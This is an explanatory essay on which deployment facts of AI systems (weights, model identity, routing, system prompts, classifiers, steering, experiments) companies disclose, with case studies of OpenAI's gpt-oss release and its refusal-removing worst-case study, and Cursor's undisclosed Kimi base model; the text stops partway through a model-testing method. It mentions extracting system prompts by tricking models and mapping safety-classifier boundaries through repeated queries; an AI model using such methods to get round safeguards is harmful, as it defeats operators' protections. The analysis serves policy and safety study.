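# Which Parts of a Deployed AI System Should Be Disclosed, and to Whom

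## What a deployed AI system consists of, and who might need to know

A deployed AI system is a service built around a trained model. It may be a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Users never interact with the model alone, because the company running the service adds instructions, filters and switching rules. The company can change any of these without retraining the model, and may run several versions at once.

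A *deployment fact* is a fact about how a deployed AI system produces its answers, rather than how its developer trained the model. Seven come up repeatedly in arguments over disclosure: the model's weights, its identity, routing, system prompts, classifiers, steering interventions and experiments. Following a single request is the easiest way to see what each one is and who can already observe it.

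### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of a painkiller for a patient with weak kidneys. The steps that produce the answer, and their order, vary by company, but the process is roughly as follows.

The company may already have placed the nurse in an *A/B test*, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. A colleague who types the same question might get a differently tuned model. Because each user sees only one version, an outsider would need many accounts to notice the difference, and would still struggle to tell an experiment from the ordinary randomness of model output.

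The service then joins the question to a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which these instructions take precedence over the user's. The model's developer and the company that built the app may each write part of the system prompt. An instruction to keep answers short could lead the model to leave out a warning the nurse needs about a drug interaction. Most providers keep their prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. Hobbyists extract them anyway by tricking the model, and collections of leaked prompts circulate online, but readers can't be sure that a leaked prompt is complete or still in use.

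A *classifier*, a separate program that labels requests or answers, for instance as dangerous, may also check the question. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Questions about drug doses are close to the topics these classifiers cover. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers so broadly that most requests related to biology and chemistry went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a dosing question would be among them. If it were, that would be a *false positive*, a harmless request flagged as harmful, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that these would occur. Users notice a classifier only when it leads to a refusal or a notice, and only the company knows roughly which requests it flags.

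*Routing* is the automatic choice of which model or settings will handle a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, depending on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. If the nurse adds "think hard about this", a different model may answer. The model may also change late in a busy shift, because smaller "mini" models take over once a user reaches the usage limit. A *fallback* is routing to a different, often weaker, model because the first was unavailable or a safeguard was triggered. Outsiders mostly depend on the company to report any of this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API (the interface that other software uses to send requests) and found none that disclosed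 the route in its responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 does, however, provide for a notice when a safeguard causes a fallback.

*Model identity* means which model and version produced the answer, and which base model the developer started from. The nurse sees at most a product name. Seven of the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample run both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version was behind the chatbot. An API name may not identify the version either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it moved through ten releases of the underlying model. Researchers can sometimes detect such a change by comparing outputs, but this does not give them a reliable version number.

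The system runs a set of *weights*, the numbers that make up the model and are set in training. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Outsiders can inspect the weights of an *open-weight model*, which anyone may download, usually under a licence, but they see only the outputs of a closed one. Even open weights don't show how a hosting company runs them. It may use reduced numerical precision, which can affect the answers, and six of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall checked did not disclose the precision. Two products can also share the same weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. They differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

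Last, a company can make a *steering intervention*, which alters a model's behaviour while it runs, without a refusal or an announced change of model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's original description of one directed at people developing rival frontier models. The methods included "steering vectors", which adjust the model's internal activity, and changes to the prompt. The user still gets a fluent answer under the usual model name, but it is less useful. This is probably the hardest of the seven facts to detect from outside, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one.

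### Users, researchers and regulators

Users decide whether to rely on a service, contest what it did, or leave it. If the nurse knew that a smaller model had answered, she might ask again or look the dose up in a reference book. If she knew that a filter had blocked her question, she could complain. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users about system prompts and found that 89% wanted some transparency, though only 27% wanted the full text and 23% preferred a summary. 73% also regarded security as a valid concern. The sample is small and full of frequent users, and people give up nothing by asking for more information in a survey.

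*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that disclosure can benefit users even though most of them will never understand these systems in detail. People who don't understand encryption can type their card numbers into websites because specialists have examined the encryption for them.

For AI systems, those specialists are largely researchers who want to reproduce results and test claims, so they need to know which version they tested. Suppose one team measures how often a chatbot gets doses wrong, and a month later a second team finds half the error rate. Without version information, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the company edited a prompt. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change that materially affects behaviour a "silent update". Six of the nine companies they examined also have contract terms that may restrict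 benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so expressly, while the other five have clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover it.

Regulators check companies' claims and enforce rules, and they may receive confidential material. They can have difficulty establishing which system a claim describes. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a regulator's test of one may not apply to the other. Reporting requirements like those in the EU and some US states are of limited use if the reports describe a different system from the one the public uses.

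### Model cards and system cards

Outsiders get much of what they know from two kinds of document. A *model card* describes a single model's intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones, its performance on chosen measures, its training and evaluation data, and caveats. A *system card* covers a whole system, which may contain several models. In the AI industry, however, the name now usually means a developer's public report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

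*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found that companies filled in these documents very unevenly. In the card for its LLaMA model, Meta broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. A reader cannot tell from such a gap whether the company is hiding the details or does not know them.

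System cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers subjects from weapons-related biology to conversations about suicide. The company revised it two days after publication, partly because it had changed one of the safeguards. Greater length does not solve the problem of matching a card to a system, either. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests is the one the document describes. At least part of this verification looks technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the deployed files, so an evaluator can later confirm that the files have not changed.

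### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have several reasons for withholding deployment facts, and the reasons protect different people.

Disclosure can help attackers. Someone who knows what trips a filter can write around it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested how much a small hint helps an attacker fool image classifiers. The attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that a model mislabels it, but cannot query the target and has to prepare the picture on a stand-in model. Across nine attacks and 181 models, the attacks did more damage when the stand-in matched the target, meaning that both or neither had been hardened against such tampering. On a standard set of small images, a matching stand-in lowered the target's accuracy by at least 49 percentage points more on average when the target was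 unhardened, and by at least 4.6 points more when it was hardened. So just learning whether a defence exists can help an attacker. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, since a chatbot user can usually try repeatedly and may find out by trial what this attacker had to guess.

Disclosure can also help competitors copy a system. The weights are the product itself, but competitors can also use a model's answers. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to "distill" Claude, which means training a rival model on its outputs. The public has some stake in preventing copying if it would lead companies to invest less. Hall and colleagues reply that industry made the same argument against openness in computer security, and that openness there grew without any sign of crippling the industry.

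Some facts about a system involve other people's rights or privacy, so the company cannot decide alone whether to publish them. A supplier's contract may forbid the company from naming the model a product uses. Records of an experiment can contain what users typed. Training data may include private material, and Hall and colleagues warn that releasing even part of a model's weights can expose that material.

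Companies also have a real motive to avoid embarrassment. A company may prefer that customers not know that a cheaper model answered them, or that a filter misfires often. This is a weak justification for secrecy, since the harm it avoids consists of people learning something true and acting on it. Companies can also easily disguise this motive by citing better reasons. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, observe that vendors who want to conceal flaws or protect business interests have an obvious incentive to talk about security instead.

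### Kerckhoffs's principle and learned filters

An old objection to the security argument comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a system should stay secure when its design is public, as long as a small key stays secret. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding the design as well may slow attackers down. But a defender who relies on hiding it is exposed once the design leaks, and until then friendly experts have a harder time looking for faults.

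Park and Park use game theory to try to prove a version of that last point. Their hackers choose between an open system and a closed one that costs more to examine. Malicious hackers generally gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones, who report it for repair. They are therefore more willing to bear the extra cost, and they make up a larger share of the hackers examining the closed system. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine the open system at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result does not automatically hold. The proof also assumes that somebody can fix the flaws that well-meaning hackers find.

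That assumption is weaker for learned filters. A programmer can often patch a faulty line of code, but a classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless from examples, and retraining it to close one gap may leave others open. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that, for this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are hard to fix, more than computer security.

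*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning and gives two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. An encryption key passes both tests. A classifier's boundary and a system prompt are poor secrets to rely on for security. Replacing the boundary requires more training, and every blocked or answered request reveals a little about where it lies. A system prompt is easy to replace, but people do extract it.

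Some ciphers stay secure when their design is public, but the builders of filters have nothing comparable, so publishing a classifier may not be safe. Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences against manipulated inputs to be inadequate, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every general method of bypassing its safeguards. Hall and colleagues add that once people know which measure a system relies on, they game it, so disclosure can make the system worse at its job. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue to this in computer security.

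### Four questions inside "transparency"

Disclosing a classifier can mean several things, some much less risky than others. A nurse using the service might want to know whether it filters medical questions at all, or only whether the classifier affected the answer on her screen. A researcher might want to know exactly what the classifier blocks. Both might also ask whether the company will tell them before they sign up, along with the answer, or months later. A company can answer any one of these questions without answering the others.

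*Policy disclosure* means telling people that a practice exists and when it applies. An *event notice* tells a user that the practice affected a particular answer. Fable 5 launched with both for its biology filter, but with only a policy disclosure for its steering safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that the system card described the steering practice, while the people it affected would see no sign of it. Anthropic later decided to make it visible. A determined attacker probably learns little from a general statement that a filter exists. Event notices let the attacker see whether the filter fired on each request, which helps in mapping its boundary, though an outright refusal reveals the same thing. An event notice can be a line in the chat window or a "route receipt", a record attached to the answer that shows which model handled it.

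The usual proposal for exact content is *tiered disclosure*, which gives different amounts of detail to the public, to vetted researchers or auditors, and to regulators. NTIA envisaged something similar, with simple labels for a broad audience and some information, such as details of large training runs, going to the government in confidence. The nurse might get one sentence about the filter, while an auditor might get its error rates. Somebody has to decide who counts as vetted, and the public has to trust the auditor.

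AI companies could borrow a approach to timing from computer security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a delay that leaves time for a repair. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 60% of respondents wanted information about system prompts at first use, and 55% wanted it when the system changed. It is harder to decide when to disclose an experiment. Telling people beforehand which version they have may change the behaviour that the company wants to measure, and telling them afterwards is too late for a nurse who has already acted on the system's answer.

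## Whether to release a model's weights: OpenAI's open and closed models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later, OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-5, and kept its weights private. The company gave an unusually full account of why it considered it safe to release the gpt-oss weights.

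The commercial reasons are fairly plain. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that customers wanted to retrain models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents the open models as a complement to the hosted ones. The larger open model roughly equalled o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, on core reasoning tests. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property private.

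### What the holder of a copy can do

Someone who has a model's weights can keep a copy that will be the same in five years, whereas a company can change or retire a model it offers through an interface at any time.

Someone who holds the weights can also inspect the intermediate numbers the model computes, of which there are millions for each word it produces. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, such as a sign that the model has recognised that it is being tested. An interface normally returns none of these numbers.

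People who have the weights can also retrain the model. A hospital, for example, might adapt it to its own records. The coding company Cursor built a product on the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5. Some companies sell limited retraining through an interface, but they can screen what customers do with it.

Retraining can also undo a model's refusals of dangerous requests, since the model learned them in training and they are part of its weights. Other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, run outside the model and don't come with the download. OpenAI explains in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems around the models and make their own decisions about safety.

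OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5 by switching off its own servers, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss. The larger model's files total about 65 gigabytes and fit on a cheap external drive. The Apache 2.0 licence irrevocably lets people copy, alter and redistribute them. If OpenAI deleted the files from the download site, existing copies would keep working. If it published a safer version, an attacker could keep using the old one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible where a model has dangerous capabilities.

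### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI announced an open model in March 2025. In July it postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Before releasing the model, OpenAI's staff tried to find out how much harm people could do by misusing it.

Developers had mostly assessed open models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker won't use that version. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

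The OpenAI team therefore simulated an attack. They trained the larger model further so that it would stop refusing requests, and then trained versions to perform as well as possible in biology or in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI kept the retrained versions private.

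The team then assessed absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk was whether the retrained model could reach the level that OpenAI's internal risk policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. Marginal risk was what the release would add to what people could already download, so the team also compared the model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

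In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. No model reached the median expert's score of 42% on one test of this skill, or the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4% on a new test built from procedures that are not available online. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on one of the procedure tests. Its lead over all three other open models was statistically clear only on the new procedure test.

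The hacking results were weaker. On professional-level puzzles, extra training produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an entire attack, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from running out of time, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching a 75% success rate on the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford that many attempts in private, but they would be conspicuous against a live system.

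OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The company cites these findings as one reason it went ahead with the release.

The evidence supports the marginal claim, about how much gpt-oss adds to existing open models, better than the absolute claim, about what gpt-oss can do. The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them, and the true gap between them and gpt-oss may be smaller than the measured one. But the tests may also have underestimated gpt-oss, which weakens the absolute claim. The team acknowledges that its training sets were small and its tools simple, and someone may get more out of the model later, when OpenAI can no longer respond. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would need.

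I find the marginal comparison more worrying as a general rule.

Two of the three rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still doing its assessment. The retrained gpt-oss had scored about three to five points higher than the third, DeepSeek's model, on SecureBio's tests, so the conclusion that it did not significantly advance the field relies on the two newer models. A test that compares a model with those already available gets easier to pass each time another developer releases one, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could carry open models to high or critical levels without any one release standing out.

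### Open models in 2026

Open models have since moved closer to the closed ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a similar gap in general capability, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about four months on average.

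One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far through it as Opus 4.5 did. This result isn't directly comparable with the zeros in OpenAI's study, because AISI used different networks and counted partial progress. Refusals hardly hindered the testing. A long run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

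The lag matters because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first such rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a lag of four to seven months held, people could download a comparable model in early 2027. That date is rough, and AISI cautioned in July that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

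AISI also warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, so the biology question remains open. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, provides some indirect evidence. It found that models were outperforming PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, where the retrained gpt-oss had fallen short. If open models still trail the leading models by roughly the usual gap, the best of them may no longer have the weakness that reassured OpenAI in August 2025. The decision to release gpt-oss looks defensible for that model at that date, but it is a poor precedent for releasing a stronger one.

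### Access without release

A developer can let selected outsiders work with a model's weights without giving them a copy. Researchers call this *white-box access*, meaning access to a model's internals as well as its answers. In one version, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers use an interface to read the model's internal activity or run retraining experiments. In a stricter version, researchers work at the developer's premises on a machine with no outside connection, and take away only results the developer has checked for secrets.

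Both arrangements would allow much of the research that a download allows, with less risk of theft. They would also let the developer decide who gets access, for how long, and perhaps what they may publish. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, though the developer would still control the machines.

The review of the gpt-oss study was a modest step in this direction. OpenAI gave SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the AI evaluation organisation METR an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. The changes included a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, so the reviewers affected the substance of the study. But reading about a method allows much less scrutiny than experimenting on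 the model. METR has since carried out a broader confidential review for Anthropic.

A developer can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short string, often 256 bits long, that serves as a fingerprint like the one Replicate attaches to its deployments. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to construct a second file with the same hash. If OpenAI had published a hash of GPT-5's weights at launch, competitors would have learned nothing useful about the model. A regulator who received the weights in confidence a year later could hash them and confirm that they were identical to the ones OpenAI had hashed.

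The hash would not prove that the company used those weights to answer a nurse's question about a drug dose, because it could publish the hash of one model and serve another. It could also serve the right weights behind a different system prompt, filter or router. A hash also doesn't show that a model is safe. Even harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision, alter the hash, so a company would need a separate one for each version it runs.

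Showing that a particular answer came from the model with a given hash requires additional tools. An auditor with access to the weights could rerun a recorded request and compare the outputs, if the company had made its computations exactly repeatable. Secure hardware could sign a statement of which files it had loaded. A *zero-knowledge proof* could show mathematically that the model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the weights, but this would require much more computation. A developer could also deposit the weights with a third party and commit to publishing them later, for example once other public models had surpassed them in every dangerous capability. Anyone could then check the published weights against the old hash and repeat the old safety tests.

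### The policy dispute

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that also studied AI disclosures, published a report on open-weight models. It advised the government not to restrict the models then available, because there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Like OpenAI a year later, the agency considered marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing tools.

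The argument intensified again in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had signed although they mostly offer closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

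The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control after release, but they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also argue that, as with open-source software, more people examining a model will find more of its faults. The comparison works for finding faults and less well for fixing them. Users of open-source software install repairs because they want to be safe, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a safer version.

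Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US, and he argues that whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. Amodei wants export controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. He also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*.

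Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, which curbs on distillation would protect. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud computing that open models run on. Still, neither side asked for a ban. According to Mozilla, which is also a signatory, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

Testing before release is more useful to argue about. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The exemption may matter little while the strongest American models are closed, but it is backwards on safety grounds because a developer cannot reverse an open release. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks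 of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export law can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A licensing scheme would also raise a free-speech problem in the US. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and would build in the constitutional protections regardless.

American rules would miss many open-weight models anyway, since most of the capable ones are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes that the US should make safer open models a national priority. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both open source and "security and controllability", and thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance them.

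On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, adds that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Treating weights and API access differently makes sense, because API customers abroad receive only a model's answers, not the model itself. Exempting published technology is also realistic, since nobody can recall it. Future open-source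 releases are less certain, because developers would still need permission under simplified licensing.

### Who needs the weights

Most users would never open a file of weights, so they benefit from its release mainly through other people's research and a wider choice of hosts. The nurse's hospital could run gpt-oss on its own machines, so that patients' details stayed in the building and the model didn't change without notice. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matches o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. It also reports that, without web access, the model gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on a test of short factual queries, compared with 75% for o4-mini. The nurse couldn't learn either fact from the weights, so she depends on people who run tests. She also depends on the hospital to add the filters that the download lacks.

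Researchers have the best claim to weights, because some experiments are impossible without them. What they learn from gpt-oss may not hold for GPT-5, so they still need supervised access to flagship models even when less capable ones are released openly. If a model stays well below dangerous levels of capability even after retraining, publishing its weights is simpler than supervising access and reaches researchers whom no company would think to invite.

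Regulators can do their job without the weights being public. For a closed model, they need a hash of the weights and the power to examine the matching weights in confidence. For an open model, they need to see a worst-case study before the release, while the developer can still decide against it.

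## Naming the model behind a product: Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and more than a million people use it every day. It offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own line, Composer. On March 19, 2026, the company launched Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on a large amount of further text, in this case mostly code. Cursor did not mention whose model it had started from.

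A developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours. As VentureBeat reported, Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes between them. One outgoing request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again.

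Cursor confirmed the finding within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a March 20 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model.

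### Credit under the licence

Moonshot had already written its own disclosure rule. It added one condition to the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that permits almost anything. A commercial product that uses the model, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A commenter quoted the clause in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, and Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) has the same wording for the earlier Kimi K2.

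Cursor was probably far below the first threshold, but it very likely passed the second. The Decoder reported that Cursor had around 50,000 enterprise customers, and an average of just $400 a month from each would bring in $20 million a month. Moonshot's statement confirmed that Cursor had permission to use the model but did not mention the display clause, which the partnership may have waived.

The clause mainly protects the developer who is owed credit. Moonshot can enforce it, ignore it or trade it for money, but a customer who wants to know what a product runs on has no claim under it. Moonshot has since asked for more than credit in its licence for Kimi K3, which requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, July 2026).

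### What buyers and researchers learned

Using a model from a Chinese developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent may break some companies' and public bodies' supplier rules. If a rule is about where a model comes from, the name Kimi K2.5 is enough to apply it. When US officials reportedly considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, a customer who knew Composer's base model could at least see that the ban might affect Composer. But a buyer worried that its code will end up in China needs to know who hosts the model and in which country. The name is almost useless for this, because anyone can run open weights anywhere.

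Knowing the base model's name helps researchers look for faults in Composer 2. If someone discovers that Kimi K2.5 tends to write a certain kind of insecure code, researchers know to check Composer 2 for the same fault, and they can look for its cause in Kimi's public weights. Cursor's further training may have removed the fault, or only made it rarer. Robinson's figure doesn't show whether it did, because it measures compute, and a quarter of the compute could account for far more than a quarter of the model's behaviour.

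The public record of Kimi K2.5 is also incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the finished model's weights as available but reports finding no training code or base model weights.

Cursor gave much more detail later in the launch month. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains why Cursor chose it. The company had compared candidates on how well they predicted its internal code, what they knew about programming, how well they tracked changing states, and how efficiently they would run. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanked the Kimi team. Yet an April copy of the launch post still didn't mention Kimi, so readers had to open the technical report to find the name.

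With Composer 2.5, Cursor kept Sanger's promise. Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!* includes "Built on Kimi K2.5" in its short list of what is new. The product page, *Composer*, adds that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own training, and that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Cursor has still not disclosed the data it used for the additional training. Cursor has a better reason to keep that secret than the name of the base model, because a competitor could use the information.

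### Whether silence paid

Cursor never defended its silence, so journalists have had to guess at its motive. VentureBeat noted that investors valued the company at $29.3 billion on the premise that it was an AI research company, and that using a Chinese base model was awkward while US-China relations were tense. The Decoder thought the most likely reason was that naming Kimi would have meant admitting Cursor could not build a frontier model of its own.

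Both reasons are about avoiding embarrassment. A trade secret has to be useful to a rival, and the model's name was of little use. Any competitor could download Kimi K2.5, but it would still lack Cursor's data and the other three quarters of the compute. Cursor then voluntarily published much of its training method, which suggests that it didn't consider even that especially sensitive. Moonshot responded warmly, so a supplier's confidentiality can't have been the obstacle either.

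Cursor's silence about the underlying model lasted about a day, and the disclosure seems to have done little financial damage. On launch day, The Decoder reported that Cursor was in talks at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion. Many other factors affected that price, but the use of Kimi evidently did not deter SpaceX.

It is hard to generalize from this case. Fynn got the name because Cursor had left open a route that it had closed for the previous model. Companies that successfully hide their base models don't make the news, so nobody knows how often they succeed. Still, Cursor risked its credibility for very little benefit.

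### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Fynn's identifier was only a label, and a company can put any label on a request. It is harder to check whether a service runs the model it names.

Simply comparing answers doesn't work, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 questions and two open models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. Small differences in hardware and software probably changed a word, and the rest of the text then diverged.

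An auditor can compare large samples of answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way of doing this that later audits have built on. It goes like this:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from a trusted reference copy with the same settings.
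3. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment.
4. The auditor averages these counts over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the samples is then:

 *distance = average within reference + average within service − 2 × average across the two*

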